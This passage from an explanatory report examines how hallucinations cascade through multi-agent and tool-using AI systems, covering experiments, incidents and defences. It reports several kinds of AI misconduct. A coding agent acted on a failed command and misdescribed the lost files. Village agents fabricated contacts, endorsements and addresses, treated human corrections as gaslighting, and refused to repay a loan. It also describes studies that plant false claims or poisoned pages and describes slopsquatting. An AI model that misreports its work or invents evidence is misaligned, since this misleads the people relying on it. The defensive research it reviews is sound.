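The 17.2 is a trace-level figure. The trace-level measure uses the tokens in each run's record to estimate how much extra computation comes from coordination failures. The paper's main text doesn't give the formula. The table compares this measure with the task-level one, whose ratios are calculated from the paper's average success rates.

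| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Task-level ratio | Trace-level measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The paper reports a task-level ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply, perhaps because it uses a different averaging method. On either calculation, a team of agents failed at most somewhat more often than a single agent.

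Independent agents never exchange messages, so the 17.2 isn't evidence of errors spreading between them either. Their errors go unchecked into the combined output. The trace-level measure also had no clear effect on performance in the paper's statistical model, after accounting for the other factors (*p* = 0.66).

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial research, centralized teams failed 36.9% of tasks, compared with 65.1% for a single agent, a ratio of 0.57. In a crafting game based on Minecraft, teams failed 71.8% and a single agent 43.2%, a ratio of 1.66. Financial research is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams invented extra jobs, such as having one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see. All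 arrangements had the same computing budget, so messages between agents left less of it for solving the problem, and a team can therefore do worse than one agent even when every message is accurate.

### One false page, many readers

Errors spread differently in the simulated community with a shared web, described earlier. When Yu and colleagues asked the models directly about the invented claims, each model accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. They then ran ten rounds in which one agent promoted a claim and five others judged it for themselves. By the end, even the most resistant group of five accepted 33.7% of the claims on average.

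The shape of the network hardly mattered for most models. With Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 84.4% when every agent could message every other, 85.6% when they formed a tree, and 85.1% when they formed two separate communities. A false article on the shared web could reach any agent, whatever its place in the network. This may explain why the network mattered less here than in Xie and colleagues' star-shaped networks, where there was a large difference between managers and workers.

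Yu and colleagues tested this by switching off the agents' sources of information.

| What Qwen3-8B agents could use | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Private memory only | 6.6% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Most of the apparent spread therefore came from five agents separately reading the same false material. In another test with no interaction between agents, the model accepted 88.1% of the claims when just one of ten search results was a false page. Acceptance stayed high even when the team prevented a possible feedback loop by stopping agents that had accepted a claim from publishing articles in support of it. Agreement among five such agents is little better as evidence than one agent's answer.

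Conversation alone had a weaker effect. Agents that could only exchange messages still accepted 27.5% of the claims, compared with about 4% when the team asked the model directly. Once a false page was in the search results, increasing the number of promoters from one to five raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%.

### Contamination through four stages

The clearest growth along a pipeline comes from Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*. In a pipeline of four agents, the share of contaminated results rose from 40% to 75%. If contamination never cleared, that would mean about a quarter of the remaining clean runs became contaminated at each of three handoffs:

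1 − 0.60 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.75

If some runs recovered along the way, the rate of new contamination must have been higher.

"Contamination" here includes preferences, instructions and personas as well as false facts. Wang planted all four kinds and had another language model judge whether they showed up in the output. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sets up a shared data-cleaning tool to write dates with the year first. A second agent calls the tool, expects the month first, and gets its analysis wrong, but the log shows only that the tool ran successfully.

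The kind of contamination determined how long it lasted. In ten-turn tests on Llama-3.1-8B, planted preferences and instructions still affected every answer at the end. An assigned persona affected 90% of answers at first but only 10% by the last turn, and planted false facts affected none by then. GPT-4o-mini also corrected the false facts, but two Qwen coding models didn't. The tests were small, with ten runs for each kind of contamination on Llama, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The pattern is still plausible, because a model's training may let it correct a false claim about the capital of France but not one about which date format a particular company uses.

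### When does the next agent catch the mistake?

That difference explains much of the conflict between the studies. Jamshidi and colleagues asked about textbook subjects, so a later agent could often use its training to correct an earlier one. Xie and colleagues planted a claim about a project's data source that no outside model could have identified as false. Yu and colleagues invented products and people that did not appear on any genuine page. The wholesaler's sixty-day payment term is closer to the last two, because a model can't learn from training what one contract says.

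An agent's own knowledge gives only partial protection, however. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen models accepted 98.1% of invented claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics. They accepted even logically or physically impossible claims 82.4% of the time on average. The models accepted almost none of the claims when they had nothing to read, so the false pages must have led them to accept claims they would otherwise have rejected.

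Independent evidence seems to help more than adding agents. In Jamshidi and colleagues' main comparison, a single model with access to retrieved documents had the highest factual accuracy, at 0.815, compared with 0.792 for a model working alone and 0.769 for the three-agent chain. But the documents have to be independent of the error, since retrieval also made Yu and colleagues' agents so easy to mislead.

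Assigning an agent to review work doesn't ensure that it catches errors. Several of Xie and colleagues' groups included a reviewer, which failed to stop the planted notice. In the LangChain pipeline, the reviewer saw only what the earlier agents had produced, so if they all relied on the false notice, their work would look consistent. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. The largest reduction, 31.4%, was in financial research, where a checker can compare figures. Yet the teams with checking failed about as many tasks as a single agent, so the burden of coordination must have offset much of the benefit.

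A different model can help if it knows something the first one doesn't, but no experiment here shows that variety helps by itself. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. Yu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10.0% of a sample of claims when the promoter ran on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, compared with 47.2% of all the claims in the main experiment. But the smaller model may have written less convincing articles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 73.2%.

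Passing work along as free text probably makes errors more likely to spread. A sentence like "payment is due in sixty days" doesn't show whether the agent copied it from the contract, remembered it or made it up. The next agent has to go by the wording, and Xie and colleagues' disguised claims show how easily that can mislead it. But rephrasing can also weaken an error, as it did with the self-copying instructions in the AgentWorm experiment. None of these studies gave agents the same information both as free text and in a structured form with its sources, so the effect of the format remains an inference.

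In the wholesaler's case, three more agents reading the same summary would probably also vote for sixty days, but a single agent that opened the contract could find the mistake.

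## Where have cascading hallucinations done damage?

The documented damage includes a user's lost files, many hours of wasted work by groups of agents, and a fine for two lawyers. Most of the harm so far is small, and many incidents that look like cascades involve only one false statement that nobody checked.

A case counts as a cascade here if someone can identify the first false statement, a later conclusion or action relied on it, and the harm would not have happened without that statement. If an employee only copied the wholesaler's mistaken sixty-day term into a letter, that would be one unchecked hallucination. It would become a cascade if the assistant paid late because of the mistake and the supplier charged a fee.

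### Files moved into a folder that did not exist

The clearest case happened in July 2025 to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on its user's computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* and a report in the same database describe the sequence:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder.
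2. The agent noted that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
3. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
4. It moved the files to the missing folder. When a destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can treat its name as a new name for the file, so each move overwrote the file before it.
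5. One file was left. Attempts to undo the moves failed.

This case meets all three conditions. The first false statement was that the folder existed, and every move relied on it. An agent that knew the folder was missing would have had no reason to move files there.

The agent's explanation was only partly right. Gupta posted about the loss as anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. A reader's comment there quotes the agent admitting that it had misread its move commands as successful. The agent also said that the commands had sent the files "to an unknown location". If the database's summary is correct, most of the files no longer existed, and anyone who trusted the agent's explanation would have wasted time looking for them.

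Gupta reported the problem on the project's GitHub page and attached what the AI Incident Database calls a purported record of the full session. Most incidents have weaker evidence, although this record comes from one person. None of these accounts includes a reply from Google about the lost files. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) mentions urgent patches, but this AI-written summary combines the loss with a separate flaw that allowed data theft, so the patches may be unrelated to Gupta's case.

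### Shared false beliefs in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals for weeks. Each agent has its own computer and a memory file, which it summarises when the file gets too long. Viewers can read the chat, the memories and the models' reasoning, so they can often find where a false belief began.

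In 2025, agents in the AI Village were organising a live event when the one built on OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts. Every other agent came to believe the list was real, and the group lost more than eight hours to it, according to Tekofsky in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. This was a true cascade, though the only harm was wasted time. The o3 agent often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, then forgot that the data was fake. The Village's organisers eventually removed the agent.

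A longer chain began while the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned the tool down in separate emails to two agents. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer must have reviewed the tool, then told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it and that this was "social proof". Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents saved the supposed validation in memory as something to include in all future outreach.

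The claim grew over tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1 had itself received one of the refusals, and its memory file contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof.

In this case, the first false statement and the reliance on it are easy to find, but the third condition holds only in part. Without Sonnet 4.5's misreading, the agents would probably not have claimed Heifer's support, but they might have invented someone else's. They had no such misreading to start from when they promoted a puzzle game, yet most of them strayed from the facts within five to ten emails and made up teachers and healthcare organisations that used the game. The agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two projects, but they had invented most of the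 addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone, which limited the harm.

Agents that share a false belief don't always abandon it when humans correct them. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it did not exist, they took this as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their own searches and discussions as evidence that the document was real.

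### A loan dispute in August 2026

The most detailed agent case from the second half of 2026 also comes from the AI Village. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* (floomf2653), written by a viewer, reconstructs the events with links to the recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold Markets, a prediction market with a play currency called mana, and had borrowed from another user. The day before the loan was due, the agent realised that it had hallucinated two Grand Slam victories by the tennis player Jannik Sinner. It could not easily sell its holdings, including its bets on Sinner, but it still meant to repay the loan.

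About two hours later, someone broke into its account and sent most of its mana away. GLM-5.2, an agent whose role was to look after the other agents' well-being, then described users' requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. Half an hour after that, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan. The next day it said it would not repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

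The viewer thinks GLM-5.2's description led to the refusal. The timing fits, but the case doesn't clearly pass the test. The description was partly true, since there had been a break-in and users were pressing for payment. Opus 4.6 also gave a separate reason for refusing, which was that repaying would use up its balance and contradict its goal.

The dispute also led to a clearer example. Claude Opus 4.5 had relayed a request that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. A day later, Opus 4.5 saw its own message, did not remember sending it, and suspected that someone had hacked or impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this explanation, and three agents drafted a post that presented the impersonation as fact. The harm was a false public account, which the viewer then corrected.

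Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", meaning they show what can happen, not how often. Only one copy of each model takes part, with one accumulated memory, so another copy might behave differently. Tekofsky also found that GPT-5.2, which joined in late 2025, did not invent resources the way o3 had. But the 2026 dispute suggests that newer models can still reinforce one another's mistakes.

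### False citations in court

Hallucinations can also cascade when people build on a model's mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that when the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by the decisions and submitted supposed copies to support them. ChatGPT had written these copies too, and they contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm US$5,000, partly because they had persisted instead of correcting the record.

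In many other cases, the court seems to notice an invented citation in a brief before anyone builds a further error on it. The filing wastes time and may bring a penalty. An institutional cascade would be more serious if a judge decided a case on a false precedent and later courts followed that decision.

A partial correction can leave the falsehood in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false statements of law. This probably made the error harder to catch, since a reader can search for an exact quotation but may have to read a whole judgment to check a paraphrase.

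Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database of such hallucinations held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

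Some of that decline may come from delays in finding cases. The programming site freeCodeCamp reports a total of 1,633 for June, so the database grew by about 700 in the following five months. Only 493 cases date from the third and fourth quarters, so roughly 200 of the added cases were from earlier quarters. The figures for recent months will probably also rise as more cases are found.

The database includes a case only if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI, and in general only if it found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 listed cases came from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), but Charlotin told Robert that American court information is easier to get. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which reached 100 cases that month (Lee, 2026,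 *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His list includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

### Software packages that models invent

Programmers install much of their software as packages, which they request by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker can register the invented name, put malicious code under it, and wait for a programmer or an agent to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

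Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. The team collected 205,474 different invented names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) reused the prompts on five models in April 2026 and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%.

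An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, between 4.6% and 6.1%. Much of the difference came from package names in correct code that were wrongly counted as invented. A Python program may load a package under a different name from the one used to install it.

Small models that people can run on their own computers may still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and without any defence they invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) also tested local models, and half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to low-quality packages that resembled well-known projects, so users would have installed the wrong software.

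Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. To see whether anyone was doing this, Churilov checked all 2,282 invented names against the registries in November. People had registered 25 of them, about 1%, within roughly six months. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others, so some of those may also have contained malware.

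The shared names had also been public since April because of a mistake by Churilov, but people registered them no more often than the unpublished ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

The models also suggested at least 23 other package names that had hosted malware before the test. They may have learned some of these names from packages that existed for a time, in which case those suggestions are dangerous but not invented.

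To count as a cascade, a slopsquatting case needs a victim who installed malicious code because a model had made up its name. None of the known cases clearly has one:

- In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered "react-codeshift", a blend of two real package names that coding agents kept producing. Yam News's *幽靈依賴* (2026) reports that 237 code repositories automatically downloaded the package within weeks. This is good evidence that automated systems rely on invented names, but Eriksen was running an experiment, not an attack.
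- In July 2026 researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants, as Kovacs (2026) describes in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*. This too was a demonstration.
- In August 2026 criminals flooded npm with malicious packages. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846. The researcher Paul McCarty told The Hacker News that the names seemed to be either AI inventions or random lookalikes, so the campaign may have had nothing to do with hallucination.

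### Why the frequency is unknown

These cases don't show how often cascades happen. A cascade becomes public only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to a false statement and is willing to talk about it. Gupta's files disappeared immediately, and lawyers have a strong incentive to check their opponents' citations. A company that bases a forecast on a false note in an agent's memory might never find out, and if it did, it would have little reason to announce the mistake. Many of the examples come from the AI Village partly because anyone can read its logs.

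Attention can also make a problem look more common than it is. The court total doesn't show the rate of errors, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, though the number is probably very large. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI on the job. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That judgement covers only filings that a court examined, and most of the work companies now give to agents never gets such a public check.

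## What keeps a false statement from spreading through a system?

Developers can stop a cascade at the first false statement or at any later step that would rely on it. They can train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, compare several answers to the same question, or check claims before they reach another agent or a saved memory. Each of these methods has worked in some tests. The later checks depend heavily on evidence that the first model lacked or misread, and every safeguard adds computing time, leaves some questions unanswered or loses information.

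### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly therefore scores better on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps hallucinations survive post-training, because developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing useful.

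Their remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the test demands. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 60% sure would average −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 90% sure would average +0.6.

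Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

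Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering nothing. The instructions stated the penalty, but this was not enough to make the models judge their own confidence well.

Training a model with such a score has proved harder than grading with it. *KARL* (2026) reports that models rewarded with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often ended up abstaining on every question. A model that can correctly answer only 20% of the training questions averages −0.6 by trying, so abstaining earns more from the start. If it then abstains every time, all its replies earn the same reward, and the training software has no differences in reward to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents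 it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

One solution is to adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does for agents that search for answers. If the agent has an estimated chance *p* of answering correctly, abstaining earns a basic reward of about 1 − *p*. Abstaining on an easy question then earns little, which matters because abstaining takes less work than a search with several steps. Another approach, which the collapse paper traces to work from 2025, has the model always answer and report its confidence, and rewards it for getting both right.

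Ordinary training may be making models worse at declining to answer when they should. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average, though that average comes from only two pairs of models.

In a chain of agents, reporting "payment term not found" is much safer than guessing, because it gives the next agent a reason to open the contract. But abstaining can't prevent an error that the model is confident about. The wholesaler's assistant had the contract in its context and misread thirty days as sixty, so it may have been confident in the wrong number.

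### Disagreement among repeated answers

A detector can look for signs of guessing that the model doesn't mention. For semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's in Paris" count as the same answer. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, then

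semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Ten answers that all agree score 0, while ten that split 5, 3 and 2 score about 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. The method needs no reference documents, but it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

Semantic entropy gives a weaker signal in the middle of a cascade. In July 2026, Chakrabarti compared false claims that began a run of false claims with those that directly followed another false claim. In four Qwen3 models, average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the claims that followed. These later claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858), although the ratio fell from six in the smallest model to about two in the largest.

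A likely reason is that the repeated answers all start from the same false statement, so they tend to agree. This fits Chakrabarti's other finding that a model's uncertainty recovers almost immediately after a false claim begins. A 30% lower score doesn't mean a detector misses 30% more errors, because the number of missed errors depends on where the operator sets the alarm threshold and how true claims score.

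Asking the model about each claim on its own in a new session may help. GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims this way in the 2023 experiments described earlier. However, checking 50 claims with ten answers each takes 500 extra calls to the model. Searching the text for words from known falsehoods takes much less computation but is unreliable. Wang found that a keyword detector wrongly flagged 83% of the answers in which a model had corrected a planted falsehood, for example by saying that the answer was Paris and not Lyon.

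### A million steps without an error

Voting among repeated answers can also correct errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

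The MAKER system made a separate set of calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, for each move. Every call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. No call received the full history of the game, so the model had no string of old mistakes to imitate. The software repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other.

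To see how well this works, suppose that each vote is independently right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes name the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, and its probability is

*p*^(*w* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins this new sequence, whose probability is

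*p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w* + *k*)

The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a partner like this, so the total chance of a right result is also (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times the total chance of a wrong one. One of the two answers eventually wins, so these chances add up to 1, and therefore

chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

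The chance of getting all *s* steps of a task right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. The table shows the result for a million steps when each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead, *k* | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
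| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The average number of votes per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), or 4.1 in the last row. Reaching 99% reliability therefore takes about four million calls instead of one million, although the votes on each step can run at the same time.

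Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only 3 votes, because the model's error rate on responses of normal length was about one in a thousand. MAKER made every move correctly. The team also estimated costs for more advanced reasoning models, most of which would have been much more expensive without being necessary.

### When the votes share a mistake

The formula fails if the votes tend to be wrong on the same steps. Suppose that one step out of a million confuses the model, so that it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With a lead of 3, the right answer wins that step only 23% of the time:

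1 / (1 + (0.6/0.4)³) ≈ 0.23

With a lead of 10, this falls below 2%. More voting makes failure more likely, and the whole task can't be more likely to succeed than its least reliable step.

Meyerson and colleagues found signs that votes on the same step shared errors. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, at most one or two steps would have had two wrong answers in the first two votes. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. The error rate rose to about 10% in responses longer than roughly 700 tokens, often because the model had started reasoning in circles. The team therefore discarded responses that were too long or in the wrong format and asked the model again. This reduced the number of shared errors but did not eliminate them, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

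Few office tasks divide as neatly as this puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, the software could compare answers exactly, and a short description contained everything the next call needed. Summarizing a contract has none of these advantages. Two good summaries will use different words, and the right way to divide the work may not be clear until someone has read the contract.

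Voting also takes more calls when the steps are larger. If one call has to produce 100 moves and gets each right 99% of the time, only 37% of its answers will be completely right, and the number of calls needed to collect enough matching answers grows exponentially with the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues have had promising early results with agents that divide up a problem themselves, but only on multiplying large numbers. They call it an open question which important tasks can't be broken into small enough steps.

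As with votes among retrieved pages, voting also does nothing about a false source that every voter shares.

### Deciding what enters memory

A false note in an agent's memory can mislead it for months, so some developers check facts before saving them. Many memory systems already select what to keep by how new, relevant or useful a fact seems, but these criteria don't reliably screen out false facts, because a wrong graduation year is as new and relevant as the right one.

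*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has a language model score each fact five times, from 0 to 1, on how strongly the source supports it, and saves the fact to memory only if the average is at least 0.7. To test this, Zhang and Li made a false copy of each true fact by changing a detail, for example by replacing Sweden with Germany as the country someone moved from. Half of the test facts were false, so a memory that accepted everything was 50% contaminated. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, as the checker.

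| Test material | False facts without the gate | False facts with the gate | True facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long real conversations | 50% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Shorter real conversations | 50% | 36.7% | 93% |
| Synthetic documents | 50% | 1.2% | 100% |

The synthetic result is close to a best case because the documents were short and clear. In the long conversations, people often implied facts or spread them over many turns, and the gate rejected 42% of the true ones. With a better checker, the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, contamination in these conversations fell to 19.0% and the gate kept 68% of the true facts.

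The artificial 50% rate of false facts makes the trade-off look better than it would usually be. The Qwen figures imply that the gate accepted about 30% of the false facts in long conversations. If only 5 of every 100 new facts were false, the same gate would reject three or four of them, but it would also reject about 40 of the 95 true ones. The share of false facts among those accepted would be about 2.7%, down from 5%. That might be worthwhile for a medical record, where a false entry is dangerous, but not for a list of a customer's preferences.

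The tests on real conversations were also easier than normal use because Zhang and Li had already put the true version of each fact into memory, so the gate could compare a false claim with it. The agent's later answers hardly improved, because it already had the right information. On the synthetic documents, where the true facts had not been stored beforehand, the accuracy score for later answers rose from 0.474 to 0.840.

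Five checks took about a quarter to a third of a second per fact. A faster version with one check took less than 0.03 seconds and did well on the synthetic documents, but worse than the slower version on the long conversations. For most agents, the extra time is minor compared with the loss of true facts.

### Checking messages between agents

Xie and colleagues, who modelled the spread of errors as an epidemic, also built software that checks every message before another agent receives it. It works in four stages:

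1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims the system has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record and marks those that contradict it.
3. The software handles the remaining, uncertain claims according to a policy. The light policy forwards them with a warning tag. The balanced policy checks those from influential agents, such as a manager, against outside evidence. The strict policy checks them all.
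4. If any claim is false, the software blocks the message and sends it back with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.

After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the software drops any claim that is still false and adds a warning to any that is still uncertain before forwarding it. Without this limit, two agents could exchange the same message forever.

The team planted false claims in three of their six agent frameworks and compared the software with other defences. A run succeeded if it produced a usable result without the planted error. The last two columns give the average cost of successful runs.

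| Defence | Runs without the error in the result | Successful runs | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Light policy | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced policy | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict policy | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| A guard on the routes between agents | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

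The last two defences kept most errors out of the result mainly by preventing the agents from finishing. The strict policy used almost three times as many tokens as the light one for an improvement of five percentage points, so it makes sense only where an error would have serious consequences.

In LangGraph, where a manager coordinates the workers, some kinds of false claims got through more often than average. The light policy kept out only 58% of those disguised as company policy, and none of the three policies kept out more than 77% of those disguised as urgent security fixes.

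Checking messages barely helped without blocking and rewriting. With no defence, 2.2% of runs avoided the error. When the team left the checks on but removed the blocking and rewriting, 3.1% did, even though those runs used about 35,000 tokens each. Without the first stage, which splits messages into claims, 40% of runs avoided the error, but the results varied widely.

The software took its outside evidence from a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company would have to build and maintain its own, and the software could correct the wholesaler's payment term only if that knowledge base included the contract. The tests also used planted claims, so they don't show how many ordinary hallucinations the software would catch.

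### Why a checker needs its own evidence

The agents that reviewed their own messages did badly because they still had the context in which they wrote them. Wang measured this by planting false facts, preferences and instructions in agents and then trying different checks. When a model reviewed its answer in the same session, the change in contamination ranged from a 14% increase, in Claude Sonnet 4, to a 45% decrease. When the model reviewed its answer in a separate session without the contaminated context, contamination fell by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

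Comparing the output with a reference made before the contamination worked even better, with reductions of 50% to 100%. But few real systems have such a reference, because a company that already had the right answer would not need to ask the agent.

Checking a claim in a separate session removes the misleading context, but the checker may still have the same knowledge gaps as the first model. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of false claims. Only 1% of false claims get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do if the checkers are copies of the same model and miss the same claims. Even a different model could miss an error in a summary that both models read, so the checker needs the original document.

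A checker can keep a false statement from spreading only if it knows where each claim came from. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents record what they have accepted, which evidence supports it and how reliable the source is. The system could then reject a change to an agent's beliefs if the evidence is weak, or keep that change from reaching other agents. The paper also warns against treating repetition as confirmation.

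In the wholesaler's system, the assistant could pass on a short form instead of a sentence, listing the payment term as sixty days, the source as its own summary, and the contract as unchecked. The next agent could then see that a second note with the same source adds no evidence. Such forms take up space in the context, and someone has to decide which sources count as reliable. The forms also help only if they are accurate, so ordinary software, rather than the model that may have made the mistake, should fill in the source wherever possible.

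Source records also let a company undo an error. If the contract later shows that the term is thirty days, the company can find the supplier note, the payment schedule and the cash-flow forecast that relied on the wrong figure, and correct or delete them. Xie and colleagues' software can use old message logs to trace a false claim back to the agent that introduced it, even if the system had no such protection at the time.

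A payment or an email is harder to undo than a note, so the most valuable check comes just before an action that is hard to reverse. This check can often be simple. A few lines of ordinary code could have confirmed that Anuraag Gupta's new folder existed before the agent moved any files into it. For a payment, a program could compare the due date with a contract database, provided that a person had entered the terms from the contract and not from the assistant's summary.
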